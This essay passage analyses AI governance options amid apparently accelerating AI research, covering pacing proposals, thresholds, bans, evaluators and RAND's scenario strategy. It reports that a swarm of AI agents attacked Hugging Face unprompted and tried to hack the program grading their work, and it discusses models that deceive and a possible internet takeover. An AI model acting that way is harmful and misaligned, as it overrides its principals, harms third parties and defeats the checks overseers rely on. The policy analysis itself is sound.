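A novelist who sends a character to work after the singularity has to decide who owns the machines, what the character is paid for and which laws still apply. Growth models rarely cover these questions. Writing the scene can expose a contradiction, such as a world in which nobody earns a wage but companies still sell to a mass market. Fiction can also show institutions and side effects, as in Stross's account of how cars brought lobbyists, suburbs and new traffic laws. Stephens finds that writers such as Stross and Doctorow examine the singularity as an elastic metaphor rather than an inevitable event.

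The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder (2011), in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, describes foresight as designing against surprise, which differs from prediction. Planners often take two uncertain questions, each with two possible answers, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. For example, AI research may or may not speed itself up, and institutions may adopt AI quickly or slowly.

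None of this shows how likely a scenario is. Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a plot needs ten developments and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Writers also choose events that make a good story, so catastrophes are more common in novels than a forecaster should expect them to be in reality. Sterling said that in his field it is better to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". Some novelists do use numbers, as Naam does in arguing against an early intelligence explosion, but they take them from data on AI rather than from their plots.

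For novels set ten years ahead, Stross used to assume that about 90% of the world already existed, 9% was predictable from trends such as chip companies' road maps, and 1% would be a complete surprise. By 2017 he had changed the proportions to 80%, 15% and 5%. These figures are guesses, and they don't indicate what the surprises will be.

Stross has also warned against treating fiction as a plan. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Stross says that science-fiction authors are entertainers and that rich men who read cyberpunk novels "mistook a dystopia for a road map". If he is right, a popular story can make its events more likely, which is another reason not to count a resemblance between fiction and later events as a successful prediction.

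## What each model implies for governance

Governments have to choose AI policies without knowing which account of AI is right. People who expect a singularity want rules in place before AI crosses some threshold. Those who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies would rather strengthen institutions and correct mistakes as evidence comes in. Those who see AI as a social technology ask who controls it and who gains. The three groups disagree most about whether to slow AI down, but all have reason to want outsiders to inspect the companies that build it.

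### Rules that have to come first

The argument for acting early is that AI could advance faster than legislatures can respond. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force forty months later, in August 2024. If AI research moved at twice its old pace, as METR found at Anthropic, forty months would bring almost seven years' worth of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, they would bring 33 years' worth. A legislature that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion before it started drafting would end up regulating systems that companies had long since replaced. To avoid this, it would have to decide beforehand which sign should trigger action and what the action should be.

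Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than observations of current models.

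A threshold based on expectations gives earlier warning than one that requires measurements, and METR's assessment took eleven weeks. But Anthropic holds most of the evidence behind its expectations, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it made the declaration at the right time. METR said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is a reason not to leave the judgement to the company alone. Anthropic says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

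Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit not to go faster. A company could exceed its limit only if keeping to it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Without this exception, careful companies might lose the lead to careless ones, but two companies that each thought the other careless could both use it to drop their limits. Requiring that the competitor be demonstrably less cautious prevents this only if somebody outside both companies can compare them.

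### Slowing the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

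His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

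Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, granting outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026).

Amodei thinks slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these dangers directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* adds that the time could also be used to improve security around biological laboratories.

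The Business Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development...*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to adopt the proposal for evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. These responses partly support Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pressures the others to match it. However, accepting evaluators is a small commitment compared with a real slowdown. The article also notes that antitrust enforcers might not allow rivals to coordinate their pace, and that investors might not like it.

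*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

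The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls the image he used for the September essay: a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he raised the slower speed to 85.

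Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate a self-improvement takeoff from the most dangerous systems. The table shows the effect of different waits under that assumption. Its last column accounts for the company being able to keep using its previous model during the wait. If each new model would double the pace of research, the company would do as much in 14 days with the old model as in seven with the new one, so a 14-day wait would set it back only seven days.

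| Wait for each new model | Total over six generations | Actual delay if each new model doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's own wait gains six weeks. Even the longest wait proposed for the law falls short of the year or two that Amodei says would make the difference, so the remaining time would have to come from his fifth principle.

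A wait also sets a minimum time for each pass around the loop, so progress can't become infinite in a finite time. With a 90-day wait, at most four generations a year could each help build the next. Companies might avoid the wait by improving a model through many small updates, none of which counted as a new frontier model, so the law would need a definition that covers gradual improvement.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. That suggests investors don't punish a 14-day wait, but a legislator can infer little from it about how they would react to a 90-day wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone involved does their job.

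AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives within a jurisdiction. In the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks that starting at home may be better. A national law would be easier to pass than a treaty, but it would give rivals abroad time to catch up, so it could last only as long as the country's lead.

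### The proposed ban

Slowing down is not enough for anyone who thinks the first superintelligence could be uncontrollable and impossible to undo. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

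The singularity model implies that legislators have to prohibit precursor traits, because if a system can go from harmless to superintelligent in a few months, a ban on superintelligence alone would take effect too late. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine Reason, objects that the earlier the precursors a ban covers, the more useful software it prohibits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the process that drives an intelligence explosion without restricting medical or legal software, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so legislators would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

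Amodei rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. The second reason is strong if he is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, since cancer alone kills about ten million people a year. Someone who believes in the singularity should therefore expect a pause to prevent more harm, but also to delay more benefits, than a sceptic who expects slow progress anyway.

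### Decisions that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that, if superhuman AI is coming, governments could leave many difficult questions until it can help answer them. The exceptions are decisions that it would be too late to make by then. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could use it to seize power, so safeguards against that have to exist beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want early agreement on who may claim resources in space and on how the law should treat digital minds. Countries may find it easier to agree on fair shares of a resource before they know which of them could take it all.

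Their test is useful even to someone who doubts the explosion, because it sorts decisions by whether people can still make them later. It helps little in setting priorities when the list of urgent decisions is long. A ministry with ten officials working on AI can't prepare for space law, digital minds and coups at once, and postponing the first two would do much less harm if progress turns out slower than expected.

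Jack Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). In *Import AI 480*, he describes the singularity as the period when scientific and technological progress outpaces people's ability to make sense of it. This definition is milder than Vinge's and doesn't require any curve to reach infinity or anything to become unpredictable. Some mathematicians could reasonably say that their field already meets it.

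He asked his audience to build more laboratories, robots and scientific instruments, as he had earlier urged governments to build data centres and power stations. The world has about ten million scientists, and he wanted more equipment because he expects a billion or more virtual ones, who would soon run out of it. He also wanted faster ways to get discoveries into clinics and factories, because thousands of new drugs are of little use if doctors can test only a handful. But he asked too for the strictest human oversight of biological research, rules on AI that does AI research, and restraint, including a slower pace of development.

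The requests to build and to slow down are compatible, since a country can expand its hospitals and laboratories while companies spend longer on each new model. Oversight is harder to reconcile with his numbers. With a billion virtual scientists, each human scientist would supervise a hundred, which leaves 24 minutes for each in a forty-hour week. With ten billion, that drops to 2.4 minutes. Other AI systems would then have to do most of the checking.

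Clark also described an economic model in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-esque conditions". Growth of roughly 8% a year would be needed to get there from about $32 trillion in 2026. That would be remarkable for a rich country, but it is far below the 30% that economists call explosive. A finance minister could believe this forecast without accepting Good's argument.

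### Resilience and the case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, think instead that governments do more harm by guessing early than by responding to what goes wrong. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes resilience to unforeseen shocks the main goal. Governments would fund research on risks, hire technical experts, require companies to report failures, and protect whistle-blowers and independent researchers. They would also support a free press and a fair labour market, which help a society cope with almost any shock.

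Sector rules fit this view because the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defence in email filters and browsers. Driverless cars show how a sector regulator can investigate an accident and withdraw a permit without a theory of superintelligence. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits within weeks. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's service, while Waymo, a more cautious rival, expanded.

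Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that governments can't enforce it for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. If governments tried, a few licensed companies would supply everyone. A flaw in one company's model could then affect thousands of products at once, and fewer people would be free to study the model and find the flaw.

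Evidence from 2026 partly supports them on enforcement. Clark reports that the French company Mistral trained a strong model on 3,800 chips and planned to publish its weights, the numbers needed to run it. A start-up called Core Automation trained a smaller model across two clusters about 9,000 miles apart, using 160 chips in each. An inspector who looked only for huge data centres would miss both. But Clark estimates that governments would need around 100,000 chips to come close to parity with industry. A rule that covered only the very largest clusters could therefore be enforceable for some years, even if everyone could build the same systems later.

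Part of the objection therefore does not apply to limits on frontier AI, which are meant to gain time rather than keep AI scarce for ever. The objection about concentration still applies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as promoting open models and competition, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

Evidence-gathering also has a weakness. Amodei recalls that safety advocates could see where AI was heading, but people who looked only at what it could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app, and few policymakers saw a reason to intervene. Learning from accidents works well when they are frequent and small, as with cars, but badly when the first serious one could be a catastrophe. Defences also have to keep up with attackers. If the damage an attacker could do doubled every six months and the strength of defences doubled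 every year, the potential damage would grow sixteenfold in two years while defences grew only fourfold.

### Who gains, and the cuts to the civil service

If AI is a social technology, how well a rule works depends on the institution that applies it. Farrell and Shalizi's account of coarse-graining implies that officials should ask which differences a system discards and who profits from that. Farmers in nineteenth-century Illinois got relief from public grain inspectors. A person whose benefits an AI system cuts off would likewise need a right of appeal to someone who can consider what the system ignored. Makrehchi (2025) makes a related argument about income in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. He expects bargaining power, wages and market concentration to shape the outcome more than the technology itself, and recommends wage insurance, retraining, competition policy and open standards.

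The same question applies to plans to slow AI down. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies in front would therefore stay there. That may be necessary to get them to agree, but a regulator should notice that rivals who jointly limit their output usually do so to raise prices. Public control of the limits, with evaluators reporting to the state as well as to the company, would reduce this danger.

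Farrell and Shalizi claim that belief in imminent general AI helped to justify the large cuts to the US civil service that began in 2025 under Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). If machines will soon do most office work better than people, there seems to be less reason to keep paying experienced officials. The federal workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025.

Some evidence supports the claim. Musk expected artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. Wired's *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents Across the US Government* (2025) described a plan to use AI agents for standardised work, which the recruiter thought could free at least 70,000 federal employees for other tasks within a year. Private employers have cut staff in anticipation of AI.

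But the wish to cut the civil service is older than the belief. In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, President Trump signed an order that would have made many career officials easier to dismiss. DOGE's supporters also spoke about waste, fraud and political control. Automating standardised forms does not require general AI. The evidence fits a weaker version of Farrell and Shalizi's claim, in which the prospect of AI made the cuts easier to defend but did not cause them. Documents showing that a department had abolished posts because it expected AI to do the work would make the case for their full claim much stronger.

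Anyone who expects a dangerous technology within a few years should want more inspectors and better-informed officials, so that belief doesn't naturally lead to a policy of dismissing experienced staff. An agency that dismisses them can't quickly hire them back if the machines arrive late, or arrive on time and need supervision.

### Whether the explosion is the right question

Smith said in November 2026 that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He had become increasingly sceptical that people should be arguing about this.

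His doubt is well founded. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face did so without an intelligence explosion, and AI that improves at a steady pace also becomes dangerous eventually. Suppose an ability must become sixteen times as great before it threatens a power grid. If it doubles once a year, that takes four years. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, it takes just under three. The grid's operators need the same defences either way, and if building them takes five years, they will be late in both cases.

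The question still matters for some policies. A compulsory wait before a new model can work on its successors has little purpose if the loop is weak. The answer also affects how much a government can postpone. Smith's objection is therefore more persuasive about defences than about limits on AI research.

Makrehchi also rejects choosing between the two accounts and asks how far society has moved along each curve. He proposes five tests, which are applied in the table to the evidence of late 2026.

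| Test | Sign of ordinary change | Sign of a singularity | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple scaling trends predict AI's performance | Forecasts fail abruptly in many fields | Forecasts much too low in mathematics, better elsewhere |
| Self-improvement | People oversee improvements to AI | AI improves itself without oversight | AI does a growing share of the research, and people still direct it |
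| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight | Too early to say, since evaluators have only just moved in |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | The limits disappear | Chips and electricity still scarce |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months | Little change in employment |

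Most of the tests point to ordinary change, but in a singularity they would not all fail at once. The first two concern AI research, where an explosion would start, and the last concerns society as a whole, which the explosion would reach much later. A government that waited for most of the tests to fail would be acting near the end of the process, so the first two deserve the most attention.

### Keeping options open

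The American research institute RAND has proposed a strategy for governments that can't tell which account is right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it under RAND's name for it, "Freedom of Action". The United States would spend money now so that it could still choose among very different policies later. RAND describes seven:

- Three assume that people and advanced AI can coexist. The United States could dominate the field, develop superintelligence jointly with other countries including China, or prepare through voluntary commitments, phased releases, independent evaluation and the reporting of incidents.
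- Three try to prevent the danger or survive it. They are a verified worldwide halt, a halt at home combined with the threat of destroying foreign programmes, and, as a last resort, scattered settlements hardened against AI.
- The remaining one is acceleration, which trusts markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe.

The choice of policy depends on five things nobody yet knows: how close the danger is, whether coexistence is possible, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme. For example, a worldwide halt makes sense only if the danger is close and countries can agree on restraint. If they can't agree and the danger is close, the remaining options are coercion and shelter.

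Keeping a policy available takes work long before anyone adopts it. Verifying a halt, for example, requires tools to detect large training runs, and engineers may need years to build those tools. RAND proposes funding this work, along with experts who can regulate AI, emergency plans and public education about AI. Clark thinks current US policy looks most like acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

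The weakness of RAND's strategy is that some options rule out others. A country that races for dominance gives China reason to distrust an offer of joint development. A model can't be withdrawn once its weights are published. Waiting can also rule out an option, because if AI research keeps speeding up, a halt may no longer help by the time officials are ready for one. The strategy is therefore better as a plan for the next year's budget than as a reason to put off the decision.

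### Where the policies overlap

The next table sets the approaches side by side.

| View | What its supporters watch for | What they would do now | Cost if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | The pace of AI research and the share that AI does | Set thresholds and waiting periods, or ban the most dangerous systems | Later medicines and slower growth, with power in the hands of a few approved companies |
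| Normal technology | Accidents, and how each industry uses AI | Strengthen defences, write sector rules and keep AI widely available | Too little time to stop a system that improves itself, and published models that nobody can recall |
| Social technology | Whose interests a system ignores, and who loses income or bargaining power | Create rights of appeal and public inspection, and keep experienced officials | Fairer institutions that still react too slowly |
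| Keeping options open | The five unknowns on RAND's list | Pay for monitoring, verification and emergency plans | Money spent on plans nobody needs, or a choice that comes too late |

Independent inspection has the widest support. Amodei wants it used to verify a slowdown, and RAND's preparedness option includes it. Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed transparency, auditing and reporting in their joint statement with the *AI 2027* group. Both sides also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Farrell and Shalizi's history of grain grading gives a separate reason for inspection, since people harmed by a technical standard can rarely check it themselves.

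Despite this agreement, people differ about what inspectors should look at. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would have them measure how much AI speeds up research. Someone worried about ordinary failures would send them to hospitals and banks, and someone worried about unfairness would have them interview people an AI system had turned down. A government could fund all three for a tiny fraction of what the industry spends on data centres.

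Better cybersecurity, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and compulsory reporting of serious incidents also help on every view, whether the returns to AI research are above or below 1. So does hiring officials who understand AI, since every policy in the table requires them.

The conflicts are over open models and lasting bans. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models in many hands so that defenders have them, whereas a supporter of the ban wants as few as possible to exist. A government could undo some mistakes more easily than others. It can let a 90-day wait lapse if AI research slows down again, losing some months of progress, but it can't recall a model's weights from thousands of private computers. There is therefore a case for testing the most capable models longer before anyone publishes them, even if they turn out to be ordinary technology. A permanent ban is harder to reverse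 than a temporary wait because the new agency and the companies that profit from the ban would both have reasons to defend it. With an expiry date, legislators would have to look at the evidence again before renewing the ban.
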